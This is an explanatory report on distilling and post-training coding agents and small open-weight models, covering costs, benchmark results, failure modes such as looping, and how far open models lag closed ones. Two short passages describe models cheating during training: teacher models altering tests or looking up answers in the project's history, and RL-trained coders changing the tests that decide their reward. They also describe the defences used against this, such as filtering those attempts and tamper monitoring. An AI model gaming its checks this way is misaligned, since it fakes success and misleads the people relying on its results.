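Both teachers are open-weight models from the Chinese company Z.ai. Devstral-Small-2, from the French company Mistral, matches SERA at the shorter length but scores higher at the longer one, and reaches 68.0% at 256K. SERA was trained only on texts of up to 32K tokens.

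About a quarter of the trajectories were too long to fit within that limit. Cutting long ones at random produced a student that scored 37.5%, while using only those that fitted produced one that scored 40.6%. The best student, at 43.0%, was trained on trajectories that slightly exceeded the limit and so lost only their last few steps. Shen and colleagues suspect that longer trajectories reflect harder tasks, and that the final steps mostly deal with submitting the answer.

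The method may inflate the scores slightly, because in step 2 the teacher model copies the format of a sample problem from SWE-bench Verified. The training data contains no benchmark solutions, but the student model trains on problem descriptions written in the benchmark's style.

### What the $2,000 pays for

The headline price of $2,000 is for 40 GPU-days at $2 per GPU-hour. It covers generating the data and training a student model that matches an earlier agent's score of 42.2%. It doesn't cover the model that scored 49.5%, which trained on about 25,000 trajectories from GLM-4.6. At the paper's price of 17 cents each, those trajectories would cost about $4,300, or more if that price leaves out the first attempts the method also needs.

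Shen and colleagues also measured how the score rises with spending when GLM-4.5-Air is the teacher:

| Trajectories | SWE-bench Verified, 32K (%) | Cost using Z.ai's paid service | Cost running the teacher themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 33.5 | $37 | $75 |
| 1,500 | 38.9 | $138 | $280 |
| 7,400 | 44.0 | $679 | $1,382 |
| 16,000 | 46.6 | $1,469 | $2,987 |

With a self-hosted teacher, the first $75 of spending raised the score by nine points, while the last $1,600 added fewer than three. Predictions beyond the end of the table are uncertain. The predicted cost of matching Devstral-Small-2 with this teacher on the team's own machines is $15,000 in one appendix and $47,000 in another. According to The Decoder, Ai2 put the cost at $400 to match earlier open results and $12,000 to match leading industry models.

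Most of the tokens a team buys from a teacher model are repeated input. An average trajectory involves 35 calls to the model, and each call resends the whole conversation so far. This adds up to about 749,000 repeated tokens, compared with 7,700 tokens that the teacher writes. Z.ai charged $0.03 per million repeated tokens for GLM-4.5-Air, and Anthropic charged $0.30 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Including training, a SERA trajectory from GLM-4.5-Air cost 9 cents, compared with 52 cents for a SWE-smith trajectory from Claude.

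SkyRL-Agent used reinforcement learning to train the same Qwen3-32B to 39.4%, which took 4,601 GPU-hours and cost about $9,200. Shen and colleagues estimate from their trend line that their method, SERA, would reach that score for $352, or 26 times less. But SERA's model learned from a stronger teacher that Z.ai had already paid to train, whereas SkyRL-Agent's learned from its own attempts.

The $2,000 also excludes salaries and the failed experiments that Dettmers (2026), one of SERA's developers, describes. The team used 32 GPUs, which would cost about $46,000 a month at $2 per GPU-hour, though Dettmers considers this modest compared with rival teams' equipment. The team consisted of one researcher, two engineers and two advisers, and Ai2 (2026) credits a single researcher with most of the work. A newcomer can avoid much of this expense by using the published code and data, which include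 over 200,000 trajectories.

### Specialising in one codebase

Since the method needs no tests, a company could apply it to its own private code. Shen and colleagues estimate that this takes about 8,000 trajectories and $1,300. They tried it on the three projects with the most tasks in SWE-bench Verified, training a separate student for each:

| Project | Specialised student (%) | GLM-4.5-Air, its teacher (%) |
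|---|---|---|
| Django | 52.2 | 51.2 |
| SymPy | 51.1 | 48.9 |
| Sphinx | 37.1 | 43.5 |

Training on one project's code clearly helped. On Django, a student trained on general data could not match the teacher even after 16,000 trajectories. The claim that a student can beat its teacher has weaker support, and Shen and colleagues give it low confidence. The student's leads on Django and SymPy are small compared with the variation between runs, and at 64K context the teacher scores higher on all three projects.

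Choosing how to filter the training data is another problem. The best benchmark scores, which are the ones reported, came from training the Django and SymPy students only on patches of 40 lines or fewer, and from also limiting the length of command outputs for the Sphinx student. Without any filter, all three students scored below the teacher. A company has no such benchmark for its private code, so it would have to build one or guess which filter works best.

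All three projects are also public, and Qwen3's pre-training data probably included their code. The test therefore does not show how well $1,300 of training works on code that was not in that data. A small model that roughly matches GLM-4.5-Air would still be useful to a business that cannot send its code to an outside provider, and SERA-32B runs on a single 80GB processor.

### What a teacher's visible reasoning is worth

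GLM-4.5-Air and Claude 3.7 Sonnet perform about equally well on SWE-bench Verified, but GLM-4.5-Air's trajectories were much better training data. A student model trained on about 4,900 of them scored 38.5%, while one trained on about 4,800 from Claude scored 30.0%.

Shen and colleagues suspected that the reasoning traces explained part of the gap, since GLM-4.5-Air's are longer and more elaborate. They deleted the reasoning from 4,200 of its trajectories, leaving only the tool calls (the commands and edits). When trained on these, the student's score fell from 41.0% to 23.0%, slightly below Qwen3-32B's score before any training.

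Visible reasoning is therefore valuable training material, so the provider of a closed model has a commercial reason to hide it. The developer of an open-weight model cannot hide it, because anyone who runs the weights sees every token. But hiding the reasoning gives only partial protection. The same method, using about 5,300 trajectories from a later closed model, Claude 4 Sonnet, produced a student model that scored 48.5% at 64K context.

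A larger project complicates the picture. Ahmad, Ludwig and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-SWE-TRACES*, describe a collection of 207,489 trajectories that four NVIDIA researchers assembled from 20,000 real pull requests in nine programming languages. They used two open-weight teachers. MiniMax-M2.5 wrote out its reasoning, and Qwen3.5-122B worked with its reasoning mode switched off. The researchers discarded attempts in which the teacher altered the tests or looked up the answer in the project's version history. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion per token:

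| Benchmark | Before (%) | After, reasoning off (%) | After, reasoning on (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 51.6 | 61.7 | 59.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 33.5 | 57.1 | 47.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 28.4 | 36.8 | 33.4 |

The student did better in the mode it learned from the weaker teacher, which wrote no separate reasoning, than in the mode it learned from MiniMax-M2.5, which did. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that a model needs more training to learn to reason for itself than to copy actions.

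This need not contradict the SERA result. Shen and colleagues removed the reasoning from trajectories after the model that generated them had relied on it, which left its actions unexplained. Qwen3.5-122B worked without a separate reasoning trace from the start. Its turns were nearly as long as MiniMax-M2.5's in one of the two agent programs (288 tokens against 313), so they may include some explanation. A student model probably needs trajectories that make sense on their own more than it needs long reasoning.

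Like Shen and colleagues, Ahmad and colleagues also found that failed attempts are worth keeping in the training data. Only 65,244 of the trajectories fixed the problem. With reasoning off, a student trained on those alone scored 49.6% on SWE-bench Multilingual, compared with 57.1% for one trained on all the trajectories. But the full collection is about three times as large, and size alone might account for the difference.

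### Choosing better attempts, and letting the student make them

Asking a teacher model for more attempts at the same problem brings diminishing returns. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Trail*, had the open-weight model GLM-5.1 attempt 300 repository problems five times each. On average, one attempt per problem solved 58 of the 300. The second attempt added 13, but the fifth added only three. When the model failed the same problem repeatedly, it also tended to edit the same files.

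The alternative method uses earlier attempts to find points where a different choice might help. In one case, every failed attempt had edited the code and then gone on reading without running the tests. When the teacher reaches a similar point in a new attempt, the system has it generate several possible next actions, briefly runs two of them from the same saved state, and continues from whichever makes better progress. The system never includes the earlier attempts in the teacher's input, which matters because the student won't have that information when it works alone.

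A 124-billion-parameter student scored 2.3 points higher on SWE-bench Multilingual and 1.6 points higher on SWE-bench Pro when trained on 1,500 trajectories collected this way than when trained on 1,500 independent attempts. Without the earlier attempts, the same procedure solved more problems during collection than independent sampling did, but improved the student's Multilingual score by only 0.1 points. A team that selects training data only by success rate could therefore easily choose the wrong data.

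By November 2026, small teams could also use on-policy distillation for coding agents. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-OPD*, tested it with Qwen3.5-9B as student and Qwen3.6-27B as teacher, using 5,000 tasks:

| Training | Verified (%) | Pro (%) | Multilingual (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.9 | 35.9 | 43.0 |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's attempts | 54.8 | 34.5 | 40.5 |
| On-policy, scoring the student's 128 likeliest tokens | 60.5 | 39.4 | 45.8 |
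| On-policy, scoring only the token written | 61.7 | 37.9 | 45.2 |

Plain imitation, the method behind SERA, made this student worse. One likely reason is that Qwen3.5-9B was already a capable agent, and fine-tuning such an agent on another model's behavior can disrupt its own. As released, it solved 57.9% of tasks, more than SERA-32B did after training, although it is less than a third of the size and the test settings differ. Qwen3-32B, SERA's starting model, was a weak agent that could learn a lot from almost any competent example. He and colleagues also kept the teacher's failed attempts in the training data, and they expect that imitating only successful ones would recover part of the loss.

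The on-policy gains are only two to four points, but they are fairly convincing because each score is an average of four runs and scores rose on all three benchmarks.

On-policy distillation normally takes a lot of hardware because the student, the teacher and the training program all run at the same time. The offline version by He and colleagues runs them in turn. The untrained student makes all its attempts, the teacher scores them once, and training then uses the stored scores. Training Qwen3.5-9B this way on about 4,000 other tasks took 416 GPU-hours instead of 1,024, and needed at most 32 GPUs at once instead of 64. At SERA's price of $2 an hour, the 416 GPU-hours would cost about $830. The stored attempts become slightly out of date as the student changes, but the trained student still beat the untrained one on every benchmark.

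The teacher can also come from a different company. He and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, which had been a teacher in the SERA project ten months earlier, with two different teachers:

| Teacher for GLM-4.5-Air (offline) | Verified (%) | Pro (%) | Multilingual (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9 | 35.8 | 41.6 |
| GLM-5.2, from the same family | 60.4 | 37.5 | 44.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 | 62.5 | 39.7 | 46.2 |

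DeepSeek's model and GLM-4.5-Air split text into tokens differently. Where the token boundaries differ, the method merges the affected tokens and averages their scores. Even with this crude matching, a teacher from another family gave better results than one from the student's own family, so a small team can pick the best available teacher without worrying much about compatibility.

In one run, GLM-4.5-Air trained on a teacher model's scores for its own 128 most likely tokens. It began to repeat itself endlessly while the loss kept falling, so a team that watched only the loss would have missed the failure. He et al. suggest that the model reduced the loss by moving probability to tokens the teacher never scored, which the loss doesn't cover.

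### Companies that continue training a released model

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, takes a more expensive approach. In July 2026 it launched SWE-1.7, which it had made by applying reinforcement learning to Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-1.7*, report these scores, with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.8 for comparison:

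| Benchmark | Kimi K2.7 (%) | SWE-1.7 (%) | Claude Opus 4.8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 30.1 | 42.3 | 46.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 72.7 | 81.5 | 86.9 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 73.5 | 77.8 | 84.4 |

Terminal-Bench tests agents on command-line tasks. The largest gain is on FrontierCode, which is Cognition's own benchmark, so that result warrants some caution. But the other scores rose too, even though Moonshot had already put Kimi K2.7 through extensive reinforcement learning. A released model can evidently still be improved a good deal after its developer has finished training it.

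Long runs of reinforcement learning often stall because the model stops exploring, and Pan and colleagues explain one cause. Suppose two possible next tokens have probabilities of 70% and 29.9%, and a third has 0.1%. If the model samples the third and the attempt fails, training makes that token less likely and the other two more likely, with the 70% token gaining more. After enough such updates, the model nearly always chooses the most likely token and learns little from further attempts. Cognition reduced the problem by excluding very unlikely tokens when the model generates its attempts.

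Pan and colleagues also spread the work over clusters on three continents, because the machines that generate attempts don't have to be near those that update the weights. A company can therefore do this kind of training without one very large data centre, though it still needs many processors.

In November Cognition launched SWE-2 Flash, which started from Inkling-Small, an open-weight model from Thinking Machines with 276 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active. According to Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2 Flash* (2026), the gains were much larger this time:

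| Benchmark | Inkling-Small | SWE-2 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 3.2 | 24.0 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 21.5 | 45.5 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 17.4 | 60.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 0.9 | 20.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 64.7 | 89.2 |
| SWE-Atlas QA | 27.4 | 50.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro v2 Hard | 56.5 | 89.9 |

Before the reinforcement learning, Cognition trained the model on a few trillion tokens of code, scientific articles and other text, a stage called mid-training. Assuming three trillion tokens, this stage would cost about $300,000, by the same calculation that gave $3,400 for DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student. That is 150 times SERA's headline price, and it excludes the reinforcement learning.

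SWE-2 Flash still trails some Chinese models of similar or larger size on tests that Cognition did not design. It scored 20.0 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 41.8 for GLM 5.3 Flash and 42.3 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, though it beat both on FrontierCode 2.0. Cognition has not released the model's weights, so nobody outside the company can yet build on it as Cognition built on Inkling-Small.

DeepReinforce, a little-known company, did publish its weights. In June 2026 it released Ornith-1.0, a family of four coding models with 9 to 397 billion parameters, which it had trained by reinforcement learning from Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5. The model learns to write its own scaffold (the instructions and tools that structure an attempt) as well as the solution. The Ornith model card compares the 35-billion-parameter version with two Qwen models of the same size:

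| Benchmark | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3.6-35B | Ornith-1.0-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 41.4 | 52.5 | 64.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 70.0 | 73.4 | 75.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 44.6 | 49.5 | 50.4 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 60.3 | 67.2 | 69.3 |

Ornith outscored Qwen3.5-35B on every benchmark, but Alibaba's next version, Qwen3.6-35B, achieved most of the same gain on SWE-bench Pro and Multilingual. On Terminal-Bench, Ornith's lead was large enough to keep it ahead of Qwen3.6-35B. Any team that builds on a released model runs the risk that the original developer's next free release may overtake its work.

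Reinforcement learning on code can also lead a model to cheat, for instance by changing the tests that decide its reward. Open Source For You's *DeepReinforce Open Sources Ornith-1.0 Coding Models* reports that DeepReinforce guards against this by isolating the environment where the code runs, monitoring attempts to tamper with the checks, and using a separate model that overrides the reward when it detects cheating.

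For Ornith-1.5, released in August, the model also writes its own training tasks. Ornith (2026) gives the reward for a new task as a product of three terms:

task reward = validity × difficulty × novelty

The validity score is zero if the task is malformed or its checks don't work. The novelty score falls as a task gets closer to an earlier one. The difficulty score is highest when the current model solves the task in 20% of its attempts. This suits GRPO, because a model trained with it learns nothing from tasks it always solves or always fails. As the model improves, tasks that were once at the 20% level become too easy, and it scores higher by writing harder ones. The 35-billion-parameter version scored 79.0% on SWE-bench Verified. The 9-billion-parameter version scored 70.6%, and a compressed copy of it runs on a phone.

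### Evidence that people use these models

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work" when it was released, but that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can now do many of the coding and agent tasks that people pay Anthropic for. They offer no usage data for R1, and "no one" is surely an exaggeration. But R1 was a weak agent, so a large difference in usefulness is plausible.

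Their main figure for current use is that Fireworks, a company that runs models for paying customers, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day. They put this at twice the volume of OpenAI's paid programming service at the end of March. But the Fireworks figure is from August, almost five months later in a fast-growing market, and the comparison leaves out ChatGPT. Token counts also exaggerate how much work agents do. The SERA team found that 96% of the tokens in a trajectory were repeated text, so a service that counts those tokens will report enormous volumes for fairly modest output.

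Ornith-1.0-35B was downloaded 2.8 million times in a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. That is a lot for a first release from an obscure company, but automated systems can download the same files repeatedly, so the number of users is probably much smaller. In *Ornith-1.0*, Willison (2026) describes running a compressed 20GB copy on his own computer as a coding agent and asking it to find particular pieces of code in Datasette, a software project. It handled the requests and a long series of tool calls easily, and wrote 103 tokens a second. Willison had raised a licensing problem with DeepSeek's Llama-based distilled models, but he saw no such problem with Ornith, since Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 both use the Apache licence.

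Cognition offers Devin's users two coding models, SWE-1.7 and SWE-2 Flash, each built from a model that another company released as a free download. SWE-2 Flash is meant for routine work such as code review and updating documentation, and costs a fifth as much as Cognition's larger model, SWE-2.

Users do not always prefer the model with the higher benchmark score. Kimi K3 beats Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's combined benchmark, but Cloutier and colleagues write that the firm still prefers Fable for daily work. They attribute this preference to Anthropic's better surrounding software, and note that developers can train a model on tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark.

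## What does the smaller model fail to learn?

Distillation transfers a teacher model's way of working more reliably than its knowledge or judgement. Very small student models often start rechecking their work before they are good enough to benefit from it, and some never learn when to stop. They also lack facts that were missing from both their pre-training and the teacher's examples. Larger students have fewer of these problems, and a few have outperformed their teachers on particular kinds of task.

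### The 2023 argument that imitation copies style

In 2023, several groups trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that they were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), using models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitators' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on standard tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving, the imitators did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes worse. They had learned to sound right, with the share of answers in an authoritative tone rising from 57% to 98%, and raters without expertise often missed the errors.

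The effect of fine-tuning depended on the training data. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 17 before fine-tuning and 10 after fine-tuning on a broad mix of ChatGPT conversations. Fine-tuning instead on 6,000 questions and answers of the same type as the test raised the score to 22, compared with 31 for ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its ability from pre-training, and that a little fine-tuning mainly helps it use the abilities it already has.

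Training on reasoning traces overturned part of this argument. The 920 solutions that Hu and colleagues took from R1 more than tripled Qwen2.5-32B's AIME score, which is more than a change of tone. A ChatGPT answer from 2023 mostly gave conclusions, while a trace shows the work, so a student that copies the style of a trace also copies a procedure. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) found that training on long traces mainly changed the probabilities of words such as "wait", "But" and "Let". These words, which would be mannerisms in a chatbot, often begin a check or a new attempt in a reasoning model.

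The claim about knowledge has held up better. Traces contain far less text than pre-training data, so they can teach a student to use facts but can't supply many new ones. The R1 students' contest scores are weak evidence here because contest problems provide most of the information needed to solve them.

### When a stronger teacher makes a worse student

Li and colleagues fine-tuned models of different sizes on solutions to the same 7,500 mathematics problems. One comparison set long traces from a reasoning model against short solutions from an ordinary chat model. The other set a 72-billion-parameter teacher against a 3-billion-parameter one. The scores are averages over five mathematics tests:

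| Student | Long traces | Short solutions | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Long traces helped students of 7 billion parameters or more and hurt the smaller ones. The choice of teacher mattered less for the small students, and only the 0.5-billion model did much better with the weaker teacher. Training on one long trace for every four short solutions raised the 3-billion model's score to 45.9, higher than training on either kind of data alone. Long traces also hurt a 1.5-billion model specialised in mathematics much less than the general model of the same size. Li and colleagues suspect that small students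 do poorly partly because they lack knowledge of the subject.

The amount of training data matters too. In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained nine models on sets of 8,000 to 220,000 R1 solutions. After 8,000 examples, Gemma-3-1B kept only about a quarter of its original accuracy, and even Qwen2.5-14B fell from 50% to 45%. Most models recovered with more data. Qwen2.5-14B was well above its starting score after 16,000 examples, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model was slightly above its own after 32,000. The two weakest models never recovered. After all 220,000 examples, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 11%, down from 14%, and Gemma-3-1B scored 15%, down from 24%.

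The first 8,000 examples raised the share of Qwen answers containing some reflection from under 5% to about 75%, but accuracy fell. The model learned the style before the skill, which is close to what Gudibande and colleagues saw. A weak model also has more chances to go wrong in a longer answer. If each step is right 99% of the time and the model never corrects itself, a 10-step solution is right about 90% of the time and a 100-step solution only 37%. A strong model can recover by catching its mistakes. On simple arithmetic, the 7-billion model's answers grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600 after the first 8,000 examples, and its accuracy fell by 30%.

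Li and colleagues used 7,500 examples, which is in the range where Luo and colleagues saw the most damage, so their table probably exaggerates how poorly long traces work for small models. DeepSeek's smallest student is a counterexample because it beat GPT-4o on AIME, but it had far more examples and started from a model specialised in mathematics.

Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, raise a more basic objection. They reran the experiments of Li and colleagues, also testing each student before training, and found that distillation had made most of the students worse. The original comparison therefore mostly measured how much worse the students became. It also used only problems both teachers had solved, which removed a strong teacher's main advantage, its correct solutions to harder problems.

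Kajitsuka and colleagues then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers were far ahead of the students, and used every correct solution from each teacher. Where one teacher was much better than the other, its students did better than the other's or about as well. But the capacity gap persisted. Among the tasks where distillation helped, the smallest students showed signs of learning more from the smaller teacher on eight of eleven, and more from short solutions on two of ten. These results came mostly from single runs on small test sets. A developer with a very small student should certainly test it before training, and should probably try more than one teacher.

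The smaller model's width may also limit what it can learn, however much data it trains on. *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) notes that networks store many more features (roughly, things they can represent) than they have dimensions. It argues that a student whose hidden layer has width d can hold at most d × g features, where g is the number that fit in each dimension. Networks keep the most important features first, so a narrow student permanently drops the least important ones, and its loss stops falling at some level above zero. If so, facts that rarely matter would be among the first it drops.

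### Reasoning that repeats or never ends

Distilled students are prone to getting stuck repeating the same text. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) count an answer as looping if the same 30-gram (a sequence of 30 units of text) appears at least 20 times. They ran models on AIME problems at low temperature, where a model nearly always writes its most probable next token. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its answers, compared with 4% for its teacher. Among DeepSeek's students, the 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 76% of its answers and the 32-billion-parameter model in 37%.

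Pipis and colleagues explain how this can happen even when the teacher rarely loops. Suppose that at some point in a proof the teacher takes the correct next step 70% of the time and restates a known fact the other 30%. The student can't tell the correct step from four other plausible ones, so it divides the 70% among all five:

| Next action | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| The correct step | 70% | 14% |
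| Four other plausible steps | 0% | 14% each |
| Restating a fact | 30% | 30% |

The student is now most likely to restate, which leaves it in much the same position, so it restates again. In one such case, the teacher continued from just before the student's loop and made progress. A higher temperature adds randomness and breaks most loops, but the students' answers are still longer than the teacher's, which offsets some of the savings from using a cheaper model.

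On-policy distillation might seem likely to cure this, because the student practises on its own text. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) tested it with Qwen3-8B as the teacher and three smaller Qwen3 students. The accuracy figures are averages over three mathematics tests, on which the teacher scored 85.7%:

| | 4B student | 1.7B student | 0.6B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before (%) | 53.2 | 35.8 | 23.8 |
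| Accuracy after (%) | 65.1 | 39.2 | 29.4 |
| Training answers that stopped, steps 1–5 (%) | 61.7 | 44.5 | 58.3 |
| Training answers that stopped, steps 6–10 (%) | 21.1 | 12.8 | 11.3 |
| Stops that came with a right answer, before training (%) | 52.1 | 12.8 | 4.2 |

All three students got better at solving problems but worse at ending their reasoning. The teacher's probabilities favor stopping when the student has reached a sensible place to stop. But along a typical answer that ran to the length limit, the teacher never gave stopping a probability above about one in ten million. Training therefore preserved the students' well-placed stops and removed badly placed ones, but didn't teach them any new ones. The smallest student had hardly any well-placed stops to preserve. Its unfinished answers often contained the right value early on, but it kept writing.

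The scoring behind these accuracy figures is lenient, because an answer counts as correct if the model marks the right value anywhere, even if it never finishes its response. One of the tests, AIME 2026, is a good check of how the models handle unfamiliar problems, since Alibaba released Qwen3 before the contest. The two smaller students' accuracy on that test was at most a tenth of the teacher's.

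Large students can fail in a similar way. He and colleagues suspect that a flaw in the loss sent GLM-4.5-Air into endless repetition, even as the loss itself kept falling. When the teacher scores only the student's 128 likeliest tokens, the slope of the loss has two parts:

slope of loss = (part that depends on the teacher) + (slope of log Z)

Z is the total probability the student assigns to those 128 tokens. The second part lowers Z, which moves probability to unscored tokens even where the student and teacher match exactly. The same method worked on a Qwen student whose choices were closer to its teacher's.

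### Small coding agents in 2026

Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, offer an unusually direct comparison of sizes, because they put two Qwen3 models through the same training for repository repair. The teachers were Claude and the open-weight MiniMax 2.5. The researchers compared fine-tuning on the teachers' successful trajectories with fine-tuning on versions that had the redundant steps removed. They then applied reinforcement learning to the students trained on the shortened versions, with a reward for passing the tests and, in the better variant, a further score against a checklist written for each task. These are the results on SWE-bench Verified:

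| Version | 4B (%) | 30B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on ordinary trajectories | 33.6 | 56.4 |
| Fine-tuning on shortened trajectories | 37.8 | 59.2 |
| Then reinforcement learning, tests only | 36.2 | 61.1 |
| Or reinforcement learning, tests and checklist | 38.9 | 63.5 |
| With guided search when in use | 40.7 | 71.2 |

The larger model uses only 3.3 billion of its parameters for each token, so the two models do roughly the same amount of arithmetic per token. Its lead of almost 25 points is probably largely due to how much it can store, although differences in pre-training may contribute.

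Guided search, in which the model generates several actions at each step and a trained evaluator picks one, widened the gap between the two models. It added 7.7 points for the larger model and 1.8 for the smaller. The evaluator can only pick from the actions the model generates, and the smaller model probably generates a good one less often.

It is less clear that small agents do especially badly on long tasks. SWE-bench Pro has longer tasks than Verified. Before distillation, He and colleagues' 9-billion-parameter student scored 38% lower on Pro than on Verified, and Ornith-1.0-35B scored 33% lower. Both drops are large, and the difference between them could easily come from the test settings.

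Some of a student's faults come from its training examples. The usual practice is to keep every trajectory that passes the tests. According to *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026), this retains repeated file views and lucky guesses, which the student learns to imitate. It also produced no data for 65 to 70% of the training tasks, because the teacher never solved them. The study instead used the human developer's fix to work out what an agent would need to discover, and steered the teacher towards those discoveries. The student never saw the fix. A 32-billion-parameter student trained on the results solved 50.4% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 39.6% under the usual method. With equal numbers of trajectories the gain was only 2.8 points, so most of the improvement came from covering tasks that had previously produced no data.

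### Is the teacher's ability a ceiling?

Gudibande and colleagues describe imitators as "roughly upper-bounded" by the model they copy, and Shen and colleagues call their own coding students "largely bounded" by their teachers. Fine-tuning rewards a student for matching the teacher's text, so even a perfect match would only reproduce the teacher's ability. Most results fit this limit, including SERA's. Its general-purpose student stayed well below its teacher, and the specialised students' two wins were too narrow to be convincing.

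Developers rarely train a student on everything its teacher writes, which weakens the argument that the student can't surpass the teacher. If they keep only correct solutions, the student imitates only the teacher's successful attempts. If they also give the teacher hints, as in *From Patches to Trajectories*, the student can learn from solutions that the teacher wouldn't have found alone. Neither method guarantees that the student will surpass its teacher.

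Reinforcement learning can in principle take a student model past its teacher, because the reward comes from running the code. The clearest case is *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), in which NVIDIA fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on solutions from DeepSeek-R1-0528 and then applied reinforcement learning. The student beat its far larger teacher on every contest-programming benchmark in the comparison. Contest problems have quick, exact tests, so this result is not evidence that a small agent can surpass its teacher on a large codebase.

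Reinforcement learning after imitation usually produces smaller gains than the imitation itself. In *X-Coder* (2026), fine-tuning on traces gave most of the improvement. Reinforcement learning then raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score from 64.2 to 67.5 on one version of LiveCodeBench and from 59.1 to 63.4 on a later one.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds new ability or makes existing ability more dependable. Akgül and colleagues' evidence from mathematics favoured the second view. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), however, a 7-billion-parameter model solved over ten more problems on each of two LiveCodeBench versions after reinforcement learning, all of which it had previously failed in 128 attempts. This suggests the model gained new ability but doesn't prove it, because a model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average will fail 128 in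 a row more than half the time.

The teacher's ability is often not what limits very small students. In *Solving Without Stopping*, problems that a student had never solved before distillation accounted for at most an eighth of its improvement. On AIME 2026, the share of problems that the 4-billion-parameter model could solve at least once in 48 attempts did rise from 40% to 70%. But the two smaller students, trained in the same way, ended up able to solve slightly fewer problems across the three tests.

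A student model that catches up with its teacher may need to stop learning from it. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) warns that once a student is better than a fixed teacher at some problems, the teacher's token scores can steer it away from solutions that work. *Compete Then Collaborate* (2026) reports a similar problem with plain imitation. Copying Claude, Codex or Grok lowered the scores of 7- and 32-billion-parameter coding models on basic Python problems. On harder contest problems, imitating all three cut a student's score from 5.9% to 2.9%, while reinforcement learning on the same material raised it to 7.4%, and a longer run peaked at 8.8%. Those percentages match two, four, five and six problems out of 68, so the contest result may rest on a difference of one or two problems.

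## How long does frontier capability take to reach open weights and ordinary hardware?

The leading open-weight models of 2026 reached a given level of general ability about two to eight months after the first public closed model did, depending on who measured the gap and how. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro took about two months. Models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card take longer, around ten months in one 2026 case. Most of these figures come from public tests, and open models tend to do worse on tests their developers have not seen.

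### How to calculate the lag

The simplest definition is a subtraction:

lag = date the open weights came out − first date a public closed model scored at least as high

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka measures the lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September, 64 days before Kimi's weights came out.

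Raschka chose that index because the same firm's better-known Intelligence Index uses different tests from one version to the next. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes the Progress Index as an estimate based on item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) sets out a simple version. (CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.) A model of ability θ succeeds at a task of difficulty δ with probability

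p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty (δ) equals the model's ability (θ), and a 73% chance if the task is one unit easier. Fitting this formula to thousands of results estimates every θ and δ together, which puts old and new models on one scale even if they were given partly different tests.

By 3 December, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Its score had not changed, but it was still the best open-weight model, and another 29 days had passed since its release. Anthropic had meanwhile launched Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368, but this did not affect the lag, which is counted from the date a closed model first reached 337.

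The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out, then drops. It is lowest on release day, so figures measured then understate the average. If a new open leader arrived every 90 days, each 64 days behind on release, the average lag would be 64 + 45 = 109 days.

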